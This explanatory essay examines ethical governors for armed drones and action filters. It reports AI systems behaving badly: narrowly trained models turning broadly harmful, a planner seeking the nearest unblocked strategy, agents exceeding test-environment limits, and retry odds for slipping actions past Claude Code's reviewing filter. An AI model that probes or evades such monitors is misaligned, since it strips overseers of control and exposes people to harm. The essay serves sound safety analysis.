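During the war in Syria, the United Nations gave the coordinates of hospitals and other humanitarian sites to the warring parties so that their forces could avoid them. Attacks hit several of those sites, and some medical workers came to believe that the list had helped the attackers. A UN inquiry reported in 2020 that the Syrian government or its allies had very probably carried out several of the attacks. The finding does not show that they used the list, because a government usually knows where its country's hospitals are.

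The laws of war accept this risk by letting hospitals display a red cross or red crescent. The emblem makes hospitals easier to find, but the assumption is that more attackers will spare a marked hospital than seek one out. The same reasoning supports giving the governor a map, though less strongly for places an enemy could not easily find, such as a clinic in a cellar or a shelter for displaced families. An army could reduce the risk by loading only the sites near each mission's approved zones, so that a captured drone would reveal little.

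### Reversed objectives in other systems

Two well-known cases show reversed objectives outside robotics, one deliberate and one accidental.

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues published a warning about drug-design software, which normally penalises candidate molecules that it predicts to be toxic. The researchers made the software reward predicted toxicity instead, and in under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidates, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design. The candidates included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) says the exercise began as a thought experiment and calls the paper a "wake-up call" for companies in the field.

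The exercise showed how easily people could redirect the software, but nobody made any of the molecules, so their actual toxicity was untested. Anyone wanting to use them would still have to choose one, make it and deliver it. An armed drone lacks this safeguard because its software is already connected to a weapon.

Three years earlier, OpenAI researchers were training a language model with a reward based on people's ratings of its text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty term, so the model kept writing natural language while seeking the lowest ratings. Because the instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else,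 even when the opening it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

The accident that reversed the model was harmful because the rest of the system kept working. A fault that scrambled a governor's code would probably stop the drone from firing, but a single wrong sign could leave it flying, aiming and identifying targets as well as before. The instruction about explicit text also determined what the reversed model produced, much as a list of hospitals would provide a reversed targeting system with targets.

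### Narrow training that spreads

In more recent experiments, models became broadly harmful without anyone reversing an objective. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) extended a result they first reported in 2025 in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The trained model then gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of the harmful answers said that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent.

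Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear in the same way when users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect comes more from the intent the examples imply than from the code itself.

The closest parallel to inversion is in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026), a study of reward models. These models give each answer a single score, which developers use to train other models. Puri and Prakash trained two reward models, each on 1,000 pairs of answers from one field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight fields, including law, sport and home safety.

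Before this training, one of the models had never scored the harmful answer higher. Afterwards it did so in 88 per cent of pairs if its training was medical and 98 per cent if it was financial, while its overall score on a standard test fell only from 83.8 to about 79. A control model, trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, scored the harmful answer higher in under 10 per cent of pairs. The reversal was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Across eight of those, it scored the harmful answer higher in 17 per cent of pairs after medical training and 37 per cent after financial training.

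*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports evidence that a model already contains what it needs to turn harmful. Blocking a small set of the model's internal directions throughout training cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7 per cent of answers to zero, while blocking an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the same small set of directions to a model that had not been through this training also produced the misbehaviour.

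Other results make the effect look less general. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the effect while the model kept at least 90 per cent of the skill it was learning. Betley and colleagues had concluded from tests on one smaller model that early stopping was unlikely to work. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. The reason the effects of such narrow training spread "remains contested", according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

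Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a defence ministry might train a model to refuse less often and accidentally get one that deceives and sabotages. Betley and colleagues' results don't support that example well, because the models they trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misbehaviour. A more likely danger for a governor is training data that treats unlawful strikes as correct answers, for example because it came from a campaign in which officers approved such strikes.

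An army that built a governor from a trained model would therefore have to retest all of the governor's behaviour after every update, even if the update seemed to concern only one kind of target. The Georgia Tech prototype has a clear advantage here because its rules are separate formulas, so a bad edit to the landmark rule leaves the hospital rule unchanged.

### Protecting the rules

Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways a robot's ethics could go wrong. A manufacturer could build in bad behaviour for profit, a user or technician could choose bad settings, or a hacker could change the rules, perhaps across a whole fleet at once. They consider hacking the most serious.

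One recommended safeguard against bad settings is to fix the ethical rules permanently so that neither users nor technicians can change them. An army could fix the laws of war in a governor this way, but staff have to change the rules of engagement, the certainty thresholds and the necessity levels for each mission.

To protect the rules from hackers, Vanderelst and Winfield consider encrypting them or making the robot authenticate them with a secure server. In the 2016 preprint of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, failed authentication disables the robot. In the 2018 version, it disables only the ethical rules, and the robot carries on without them. That might be tolerable for a car, which still has its ordinary collision avoidance. For an armed drone, it would amount to deleting the governor, and an enemy could do it by jamming the link to the server.

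A drone should therefore refuse to fire if it cannot authenticate its rules. Jamming could then disarm it, which is a military disadvantage but not a danger to civilians. The army could prevent this by digitally signing the rules, so that the drone could check them on board without a radio link. The signature would also have to cover the program, the thresholds and the table of acceptable harm, since a change to any of them could undo the rules. As Vanderelst and Winfield point out, these measures would not stop an attacker who stole the keys.

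Staff could also test the governor before each mission on cases with known answers, such as a convoy parked against a hospital wall. A reversed governor would fail immediately. Such tests would catch accidents like OpenAI's, but a dishonest manufacturer could evade them, as Volkswagen did in the diesel scandal. Vanderelst and Winfield mention that scandal as an example of corporate misconduct. The cars' software detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them.

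Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering cannot guarantee the security of ethical robots, and that regulation and legislation are also needed. Laws can deter contractors, technicians and some hackers. They do much less to deter a government that wants to attack civilians, because that government controls access to the robots and gives the orders, and the laws of war already forbid such attacks.

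### Winfield's change of mind

Winfield drew different conclusions from the same experiment in 2016 and 2018. In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), he wrote that the benefits of ethical robots "far outweigh the risks" and that the answer was to make their ethics impossible to hack. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he wrote "Now I'm not so sure". He now doubted that it was wise to build ethical decisions into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even with strong governance.

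His doubts are strongest for robots that would otherwise be fairly harmless. A care robot may get most of its information about a patient's fears and habits from its ethical component, so inverting that component could create a new danger. An armed drone is dangerous without a governor, and an attacker who controlled it would gain little more from reversing the governor than from deleting it. The main exceptions are the governor's map of protected places and its search that ranks weapon release positions by harm.

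For armed robots, a more important risk raised in the 2018 paper may be that ethical robots could "lull us into a false sense of security". As with the ethical adaptor, having a governor might lead commanders to send drones on missions they would otherwise have avoided. If someone had tampered with the governor, or a programmer had got a sign wrong, civilians would be in more danger than if the drone had never had one.

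## What a filter that can only say no can and cannot ensure

Even a governor that nobody has tampered with has limits, because it controls the robot almost entirely by refusing. It belongs to a wider class of components, action filters, which can block an agent's proposed actions but cannot propose their own. Let *a* be the proposed action, *o* the information the filter receives, and *A*(*o*) the set of actions it permits on that information. The filter's output is then

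*F*(*o*, *a*) = *a* if *a* is in *A*(*o*), and ∅ if it is not

where ∅ means taking no action.

Arkin and colleagues use similar notation to define the governor's job, which is to turn any unethical use of lethal force into ∅ or an acceptable alternative. The prototype acted as a pure filter when it blocked the attack on the cemetery, but it went slightly further when it moved a bomb's release point away from the hospital, because it chose part of the action itself.

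The definition guarantees that the robot carries out only actions in *A*(*o*), whatever its base controller. Even if engineers replaced the controller with a neural network that nobody understands, they would have to check only the filter, which may be a few formulas that a lawyer can read. Adding a second filter can never release a strike that the first would have blocked, because two in a row let through only what both permit. The prototype's override does not work this way, so a stop signal could release a weapon. When a filter blocks too much, the usual result is a missed opportunity to attack.

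In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a program's steps and stop it can enforce only rules that something bad must never happen, which computer scientists call safety properties. "No strike on a hospital" is one, and so is "no strike without an earlier warning", as long as the monitor keeps a record of warnings. The laws of war also contain rules that require action, such as "warn the hospital" and "collect the wounded", and the monitor can't enforce these. Adding a deadline doesn't help, since stopping the robot doesn't deliver the warning.

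### Minimally-just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose "minimally-just AI", or MinAI, which could only call off strikes on targets people had already chosen. As the weapon approached, its sensors would watch the target area. If they detected an unexpected protected object or behaviour, such as a red cross, a listed hospital or a signal of surrender, the weapon would abandon the strike and follow a failsafe instruction. Designers would fix the list of protected things in advance.

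Galliott and Scholz place Arkin's governor at the "maximally-just" end of the scale, opposite MinAI, because it tries to work out everything that is permissible, including proportionality. They argue that this extra reasoning creates more chances for fatal errors. In their view, armed forces have a moral duty to develop MinAI, while developing a maximally-just system would at best be good but not required. They overstate the prototype's complexity by crediting it with "complex deontic and predicate logic" when it used only true-or-false formulas. But they are right that it needs many more facts than MinAI to be correct.

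The two designs also have opposite defaults. The governor blocks a strike unless the robot has identified the target and an order covers it. MinAI allows a strike unless it detects something protected, so if it misses a red cross, the strike goes ahead. This is acceptable in a missile that an officer has aimed, because without MinAI the missile would have struck anyway. It would be a poor safeguard for an autonomous weapon, because nobody would have checked the target first.

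Galliott and Scholz hope to prevent incidents such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. This happened at Grdelica, Serbia, in April 1999, when a NATO aircraft hit a train and killed at least ten people. MinAI as they describe it would probably not have stopped the bomb, because a passenger train displays no protected emblem, appears on no list of protected sites and cannot surrender. Designers could add a rule about civilian vehicles, but the weapon would then need to recognise them and assess whether destroying the bridge justified the harm. Each such addition brings MinAI closer to the system they wanted to avoid.

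MinAI's proponents expect enemies to abuse the filter, for example by painting a red cross on a barracks, which the laws of war forbid. Staff could check suspicious emblems with the Red Cross, and the weapon would react only to emblems that staff had not expected. If officers established that an emblem was false, they could list it and the strike would go ahead. But an officer could list the emblem on a real hospital in the same way, and the filter would not prevent the attack, though a log would record the decision for later review. MinAI therefore protects people much better from mistakes than from a commander who intends to kill them.

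Their reply about damage to the weapon is weaker. They argue that if defenders destroy the weapon's sensors in self-defence, the target is not behaving like a humanitarian object, so the filter is unnecessary. But soldiers in a trench might jam the sensors while a clinic 200 metres away has done nothing to lose its protection.

Galliott and Scholz also discuss paint patterns that fool image recognition. In one experiment, marks resembling ordinary wear made a program classify every stop sign as a speed limit sign. Other researchers replied that a detector, which must find the sign in a whole scene, still recognised the altered signs every time. Galliott and Scholz accepted this but called for more research. However, in August 2018 researchers including members of the original team reported a stop sign that a widely used detector missed in about 85 per cent of video frames indoors and 64 per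 cent outdoors. The same trick could work on a hospital's emblem. Galliott and Scholz's proposal to publish MinAI's code and training images, so that anyone could test it, would at least help to find such failures.

Galliott and Scholz (2020), in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, later listed complacency and a transfer of responsibility as possible consequences of MinAI. Complacency would be especially damaging because MinAI relies on people to choose the target carefully.

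### When doing nothing is wrong

A missile in flight will hit something, so taking no action is not an option. If it detects a red cross five seconds before impact, it has to divert, so someone must have found empty ground within reach before the launch. Air crews already prepare for this with guided bombs, which they can steer away from a target at the last moment.

The law sometimes requires action. Under Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention, the parties must take all possible measures after a battle at sea to search for and collect the shipwrecked. An unmanned vessel that had lawfully sunk a warship could then sail away from the crew in the water. Its filter would not prevent this, because leaving is not a use of force. The filter also could not make the vessel stay, drop a life raft or report the survivors' position.

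Defending other people raises a harder problem. Suppose a drone is escorting a convoy of aid trucks when a gunman opens fire on the drivers. The base controller proposes to shoot him, but the drone's orders cover only attacks on vehicles, so the governor blocks the shot and the drivers die.

Wrongly refusing an action is therefore safe only if doing nothing is safe. That is a good assumption for a drone hunting convoys from high altitude, where every refusal leaves the world as it was, but a bad one for a robot with people in its care, who may be harmed if it does nothing.

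### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Suppose a town stands on an island with two bridges, both of which carry enemy supplies as well as the town's food and ambulances. Destroying one bridge could be lawful because the other would remain, but destroying both would cut the town off, and the harm might then be excessive. A filter that judges each strike alone would permit both, because it would assess the second strike as if the first bridge were still standing.

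Keeping the map up to date would solve this for a single drone. But if two drones attack different bridges in the same minute, each filter correctly finds that the other bridge is standing. The drones would need a shared record in which one reserves its target before the other decides. The record has to work over a radio link, so they would also need a rule for when the link fails, the cautious one being that neither fires.

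Banking law deals with people who exploit such a gap on purpose. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers divide a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report. Congress made this an offence. An army could similarly set limits for a whole day or district and forbid planners to divide a strike to stay under them. But software would have to recognise when a strike had been divided, which is much harder than adding up deposits.

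### What never reaches the filter

Arkin's governor examines only lethal actions, so anything else the drone does bypasses it. A drone could film a hospital and send the coordinates to an artillery battery, or fly low over a column of refugees until they ran into a minefield, without the governor reporting a breach.

The computer security principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to anything that needs protection. Applied to the drone, it would put a filter on the radio and the flight controls too. The rules for these filters would be harder to write, since a drone should send an image of a hospital when it is warning others to avoid the building.

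A filter works best when there are few ways to do harm and people can list them. Arkin accepts this. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, an interview with Weng (2017), he said his group had never tried to encode all the laws of war, and he recommended such robots only for narrow tasks such as clearing a building or countering a sniper. He also wanted to confine them to high-intensity combat between states, where he thought they would perform more predictably than in a modern counter-insurgency.

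### A planner that tries again

After a refusal, the robot's planner can look for another way to do the job, which is often useful. If the filter rejects a strike because a convoy is too close to a hospital, the planner can wait until the convoy has driven on. But a planner that keeps adjusting a bad proposal also has more chances to produce a version that the filter wrongly permits.

If the filter misses a forbidden action with probability *p*, and its errors on different tries are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *n* tries is

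1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Miss rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a filter catches 99 per cent of forbidden strikes, a planner that attempts 100 of them has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. To keep that chance down to 1 per cent, the filter could miss only one forbidden strike in 10,000.

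Real tries are seldom independent. If a planner proposes nearly the same strike 100 times, a filter that was right the first time will probably be right every time, and the true risk is well below 63 per cent. A capable planner changes whatever led to the refusal, which makes the risk higher. Suppose that the landmark rule in the cemetery scenario covers targets within 50 metres. A planner given the reason for the refusal could wait until the soldiers had walked 51 metres from the cemetery, still surrounded by the relatives they had come with. The landmark rule would no longer apply, but the relatives it had happened to protect would be in as much danger as before.

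Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". If people forbid a machine's plan for reaching a goal, its next plan will tend to be the closest one they forgot to forbid. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a related "loophole principle" in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally be unable to write prohibitions that stop it from doing so or from doing something equivalent. He compares this to tax law, where legislators keep closing loopholes and taxpayers with a strong incentive keep finding more. He concludes that it is better to build machines without the incentive than to keep adding rules.

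The principle depends on how well the machine can search. The prototype's drone flew a fixed route and resumed its mission after a refusal, so it could not have exploited anything. Arkin told Weng that his group had also "engineered out" most learning from the military design, for fear that a robot would generalise about targets in the field. A modern controller that learns by trial and error would treat the filter as one more feature of its environment. This concern is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their agents had gone beyond the limits of test environments.

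The governor's own search has a milder version of the same flaw, even if no one intends it. It compares many release positions and keeps the one with the lowest estimated harm. If ten positions would each kill five civilians, and each estimate has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly coming out at one, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one estimate is wrong. The governor would then choose a position with a wrong estimate because of the error. This becomes more likely as the governor compares more positions.

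An army could limit how many times the planner may retry, or give the reason for a refusal to the operator instead of the planner. Either measure would also stop the planner from finding some good alternatives, such as waiting for the convoy to move.

### Shields and barrier functions

Control engineers have long had to constrain machines that cannot just stop. Their filters replace a dangerous action with a safe one and look ahead to make sure a safe action will still be available a moment later.

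Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described one such method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, and a shield prevents the dangerous errors. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic and supply a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then works out every situation from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action it chooses.

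A simplified version of one of their tasks shows why looking ahead matters. A tank holds 100 litres, and an open valve adds up to 2 litres a second. Whenever the controller moves the valve, it must leave it there for three seconds. If the tank contains 95 litres, opening the valve is safe for the next second, when the level will be at most 97. But the level could reach 101 after three seconds, and the controller can't close the valve before then. The shield therefore refuses to open it above 94 litres. An ordinary filter would permit each step because each is harmless on its own, so the shield solves the same kind of problem as the two bridges, provided that the model is right.

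Control barrier functions, which Aaron Ames and colleagues developed in the 2010s, do something similar for continuous movement. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and require that

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a positive constant. The machine may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down as it does so. If *h* is a helicopter drone's distance from the edge of its approved zone and *γ* is 0.1 per second, the drone may fly towards the edge at 50 metres a second from 500 metres away, but only at 10 metres a second from 100 metres. At each moment the filter picks the permitted control input closest to the one the controller proposed, so it interferes as little as possible.

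The condition is useful only if the machine can obey it. A fixed-wing drone stalls if it flies too slowly, so it cannot stop at the edge of the zone and has to turn away. If its tightest turn has a radius of 300 metres and it is heading straight for the edge, it must start turning at least 300 metres before reaching it. The safe region therefore has to exclude positions inside the zone from which the drone can no longer avoid leaving.

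Since 2014, a system on American F-16 fighters has calculated whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. At the last moment when recovery is still possible, it takes control from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It has saved more than ten pilots, several of whom had lost consciousness. A filter that could only cancel the pilot's commands would not have saved the unconscious pilots, because they were giving no commands to cancel.

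A governor can nearly always hold fire, which is usually the safe action, so it needs shields and barrier functions less than an aircraft does. These methods could still give firm guarantees about zone boundaries, the number of strikes or the distance between a blast and a mapped hospital. But both need a mathematical model of how the relevant quantities change, and nobody has an equation for whether a man intends to surrender or whether 15 deaths are excessive.

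### Runtime filters for software agents

Most recent work on action filters concerns language-model agents, which can run code, send messages and control devices. A runtime filter checks each action before it takes effect, much as an ethical governor checks a strike.

Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun published AgentSpec, a language for writing such rules, in 2025. Each rule names an event to check, a condition and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking a person. Rules written by people prevented unsafe actions in over 90 per cent of cases with coding agents and in all cases with simulated household robots, and added only milliseconds of delay. Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, caught 71 per cent of the hazards in the household tasks, and 96 per cent of what they flagged was hazardous. In driving, o1's rules prevented violations of traffic law in five of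 eight scenarios. Writing the rules was still the difficult part, as it was for Arkin's group.

ShieldAgent, which Zhaorun Chen, Mintong Kang and Bo Li presented the same year, turns written policies into rules that it can check against an agent's actions. On average it caught about 90 per cent of the violations in the researchers' tests. CaMeL, a stricter design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, is designed to protect agents from instructions hidden in the emails and web pages they read. It tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any action that would use the data in a forbidden way. Agents completed 77 per cent of a standard set of tasks with this protection and 84 per cent without it. In return for the lower completion rate, CaMeL gives a firm guarantee, which is possible because its filter has information about the data's origin that most filters lack.

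In March 2026, Anthropic published results from a filter in everyday use. Claude Code, its programming agent, can take many actions without asking the user, while a separate model reviews the riskier ones. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. The filter wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

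After a refusal, the agent learns the reason and may look for a safer way to do the task. If the filter blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and wait for the user. This limit on retries is sensible, but it cannot make up for a high miss rate. If the filter's errors were independent, an agent that tried three variants of an action as hard to judge as those 52 would have a 43 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

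These results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They also mostly measure how a filter handles a fixed set of bad actions, while the loophole principle is about an agent that searches for new ones. A programmer can usually restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody could undo the strikes that a governor with the same miss rate would let through.

### Rules inside each behaviour

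Arkin's ethical behavioural control would reduce the need for refusals by building the rules into the base controller. His robots combine many simple behaviours, each of which turns something the robot perceives into a response, such as "avoid obstacle" or "engage target". In the notation that Briggs reproduces from the 2009 book, every behaviour *βᵢ* must satisfy

{∀ *sⱼ* | *βᵢ*(*sⱼ*) → (*rᵢⱼ* ∉ *R*ₗ₋ᵤₙₑₜₕᵢ꜀ₐₗ)}

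Whatever stimulus *sⱼ* the behaviour perceives, its response *rᵢⱼ* must not be an unlawful use of lethal force. Briggs compares this to not shovelling too much coal into Watt's steam engine in the first place.

Building the rules into a robot's behaviours is attractive because, if the behaviours never produce an unlawful strike, there is no refused plan to modify. An engineer could also give each behaviour only the rules that concern it, so a behaviour for attacking vehicles would check for hospitals but would not need rules about prisoners.

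However, the condition on each behaviour does not guarantee a lawful result. The robot weights the responses of all its behaviours and combines them into one action, and permitted responses can combine into a forbidden one. Suppose one behaviour aims at a truck to the left of a house, and another aims at a truck to the right. Each choice might be lawful, but if the robot averages the two aim points, it hits the house. A coordinator that always picked a single response would avoid this error. A robot that combines responses still needs a check on the final action, and Arkin's design keeps the governor for that.

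Building rules into behaviours also gives up the filter's main advantage, that engineers can add it without changing the controller. They would have to rewrite every behaviour and check it again after each change. This approach would not correct a wrong identification either, because the behaviours and the governor rely on the same perception system. Arkin described his proposal as "initial thoughts" and expected it to need much more research before general use.

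### A governor that intervenes

Arkin's later work on health care uses a governor to start actions instead of blocking them. Shim and Arkin's *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* describes a governor for a robot that assists Parkinson's patients and their caregivers. The disease can stiffen the muscles of the face, so caregivers may misread a patient's blank expression, which harms the relationship. The robot speaks or gestures only when it detects one of six problems.

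| Problem | What the robot detects | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Yelling | A voice well above the patient's own average for some time | "Let's calm down now." |
| Foul language | More than a set number of offensive words | The same |
| Interrupting | Patient talking over the caregiver, except for sounds such as "uh-huh" | The same |
| Withdrawal | Long silence from the patient | A question about how the patient feels, or a joke |
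| Leaving early | No pressure on the patient's seat for some time | A request to come back |
| Danger | A situation on a list drawn partly from medical records | A request to stop |

The software kept the earlier governor's rule format and added one field that specifies a response. The old labels also changed meaning. A prohibition in the military prototype limits what the robot may do, but here it limits what the patient may do, and the robot acts when the patient breaks it.

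Unlike Schneider's monitor, this governor can therefore make something happen. If several rules apply, it puts safety first, and it may combine gestures from different responses but speaks only one phrase at a time. It also keeps a short history, so if the same problem recurs after an intervention, the robot drops that intervention as ineffective. The design gives only two phrases for calming an angry patient, and Shim and Arkin do not describe what the robot should do if both fail.

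A component that acts can also cause harm through its actions. People with Parkinson's often speak very softly, so the rule about withdrawal could lead the robot to ask a patient who is trying to talk why she is so quiet. The rule about yelling adjusts to the patient's normal volume, but Shim and Arkin describe no such adjustment for silence. An occupational therapy expert who reviewed the design warned that the interventions should not blame patients, and the researchers revised them. Even so, five of the six rules concern only the patient's conduct. Arkin told Weng that the robot would step in when either the patient or the caregiver started to yell, but this version has no rule about a caregiver who yells.

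The published evaluations are limited. Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, describes interviews in which people aged 60 or over watched videos of the robot intervening and judged whether it had responded appropriately. In February 2017 Arkin said tests with patients had not yet begun. Viewers' opinions can help improve the robot's phrases, but they cannot show whether the robot helps a real patient and caregiver get along.

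A later project moved further from the filter. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019) planned a robot that would get recommendations from several ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, and choose among them partly based on the emotional state of the people present. One test was whether a robot playing a game with a child should lose on purpose. A robot that can decide to deceive a child for the child's good has far more discretion than a governor and would be far harder for an inspector to predict.

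The intervening design would suit a weapon better, as long as its responses involved no force. A drone could broadcast a warning, send a hospital's position to friendly forces with an instruction to avoid it, or call for medical help after a strike. These responses would fulfil duties that refusing to attack cannot, and a false alarm would usually do little harm. But a warning can reveal the drone, and a call for help can draw medics into an ambush. A governor with the power to shoot the gunman who attacks the aid trucks would need a filter of its own.

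## Whether robots could fight more lawfully than soldiers

A governor that makes mistakes could still save lives if soldiers make more mistakes. Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that they do. He doesn't expect any robot to behave perfectly in battle, but he is convinced that robots "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing".

### Arkin's argument

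The argument has five steps:

1. Soldiers regularly break the laws of war, even when trained to obey them.
2. Fear, anger, the wish for revenge and misread situations cause many of these violations.
3. Engineers can build robots without these weaknesses and with better senses.
4. Such robots could therefore commit fewer violations than soldiers do.
5. Fewer violations would mean fewer civilian deaths, so the research is worth pursuing.

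Arkin gives six reasons for the third step:

- A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, even if the delay destroys it.
- Its sensors may eventually observe a battlefield better than people can, for example with radar that sees through walls.
- It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement.
- It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe.
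- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- In a mixed team, it could watch everyone's conduct and report violations, and its presence alone might prevent some.

The claims that robots could fight more lawfully than soldiers are mostly forecasts. Arkin writes that robots may come to outperform people and that it is too early to tell whether his project will succeed.

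Noel Sharkey objects to the wording of the claim as well as its substance. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he imagines a care home whose owner turns down the heating to save money, until a court makes him install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, because people made the moral decision to install it. Sharkey thinks words like "ethical" and "humane" lead officials to assume that a robot can reason about right and wrong. That worry is reasonable, but an army that used robots might still commit fewer violations than one that used soldiers, whatever anyone called the robots.

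### What American troops reported in 2006

Arkin's main evidence for the first two steps is a US Army survey from the war in Iraq, by the fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV). *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that between August and October 2006 the team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines and held focus groups. Earlier teams had studied only mental health, but commanders in Iraq asked this one to examine battlefield ethics too, so that the army could improve its training.

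The questionnaires were anonymous. Arkin quotes these results, among others:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Had damaged Iraqi property, or hit or kicked a noncombatant, when it was not necessary | About 10% | About 10% |
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
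| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Well over a third of each group would also have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. Troops who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely as others to have mistreated noncombatants.

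These figures are alarming, and the next survey, which covered 2,195 soldiers in 2007, found similar ones. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that in both surveys 6 per cent of soldiers admitted hitting or kicking a noncombatant unnecessarily, and 13 or 14 per cent admitted damaging property.

However, published accounts of the 2006 survey don't fully agree. Warner and colleagues give a figure of 13 per cent for property damage alone, which is higher than the army's 10 per cent for property damage and physical mistreatment together, although the army's figure also includes marines. Warner and colleagues also say that 44 per cent of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, while Arkin's figure implies 55 per cent.

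### Why the survey does not give a violation rate

The survey counted people who admitted doing something at least once, so a soldier who needlessly broke one door in nine months would count the same as a soldier who broke one every night. To compare soldiers with a robot, researchers would need the number of violations per decision to use force.

The misconduct in the table also differs from the misconduct a governor is meant to prevent. The survey's measure of mistreatment covers kicking people and wrecking their belongings, but not unlawful shootings or air strikes. A drone would avoid kicking people only because it would not be in the house with them.

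Self-reports can also err in either direction. Some troops will have hidden what they did, even though their answers were anonymous. The questions also left soldiers to judge what was "necessary". Warner and colleagues say this was meant to encourage honest answers, but two soldiers who did the same thing could answer differently.

Attitudes are even weaker evidence of conduct. At the briefing on the survey, the Army's acting surgeon general, Major General Gale Pollock, said that troops were "not acting on those thoughts" and were not torturing people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. She had an obvious interest in saying so, and the survey could not show whether she was right. The 2007 survey also offered five answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. If the 2006 survey used the same scale, the 53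 per cent of soldiers who didn't agree that noncombatants deserve respect include those who chose the neutral answer.

Arkin also cites a 1975 study of Vietnam veterans. All the men who had been in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or helped in the murder of noncombatants. This measure combines witnesses with killers, so a single massacre seen by a hundred men would add a hundred people to the total.

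This evidence is enough for Arkin's first step, because nobody seriously doubts that soldiers commit war crimes. It does not support his further conclusion that it is unrealistic to expect "normal human beings" to follow the laws of war in battle, since about nine in ten troops in the survey reported neither form of mistreatment.

### Which causes a robot would remove

The second step needs evidence that emotions cause violations. The link between anger and mistreatment fits this claim, but it could also arise because combat makes troops angrier, as many veterans describe, and also brings them into contact with more civilians. When Warner and colleagues analysed several possible causes together, including post-traumatic stress, combat exposure was the only significant predictor of mistreatment. Each additional point on their 45-point scale of combat exposure raised the odds of mistreatment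 by about 7 per cent, so ten more points would roughly double them. Their analysis didn't include anger, so it doesn't show whether combat leads to mistreatment by provoking rage or by putting soldiers in more situations where mistreatment is possible.

Arkin lists other causes of war crimes from military and historical writing. An autonomous weapon would remove some of them, but others would remain in a different form:

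| Cause on Arkin's list | What happens with an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|
| Revenge, frustration, pleasure in killing | The robot has none of these, but the people who write its orders may |
| Poor training | Engineers may train or test the software badly |
| No clearly defined enemy | The robot has the same difficulty telling who is a fighter |
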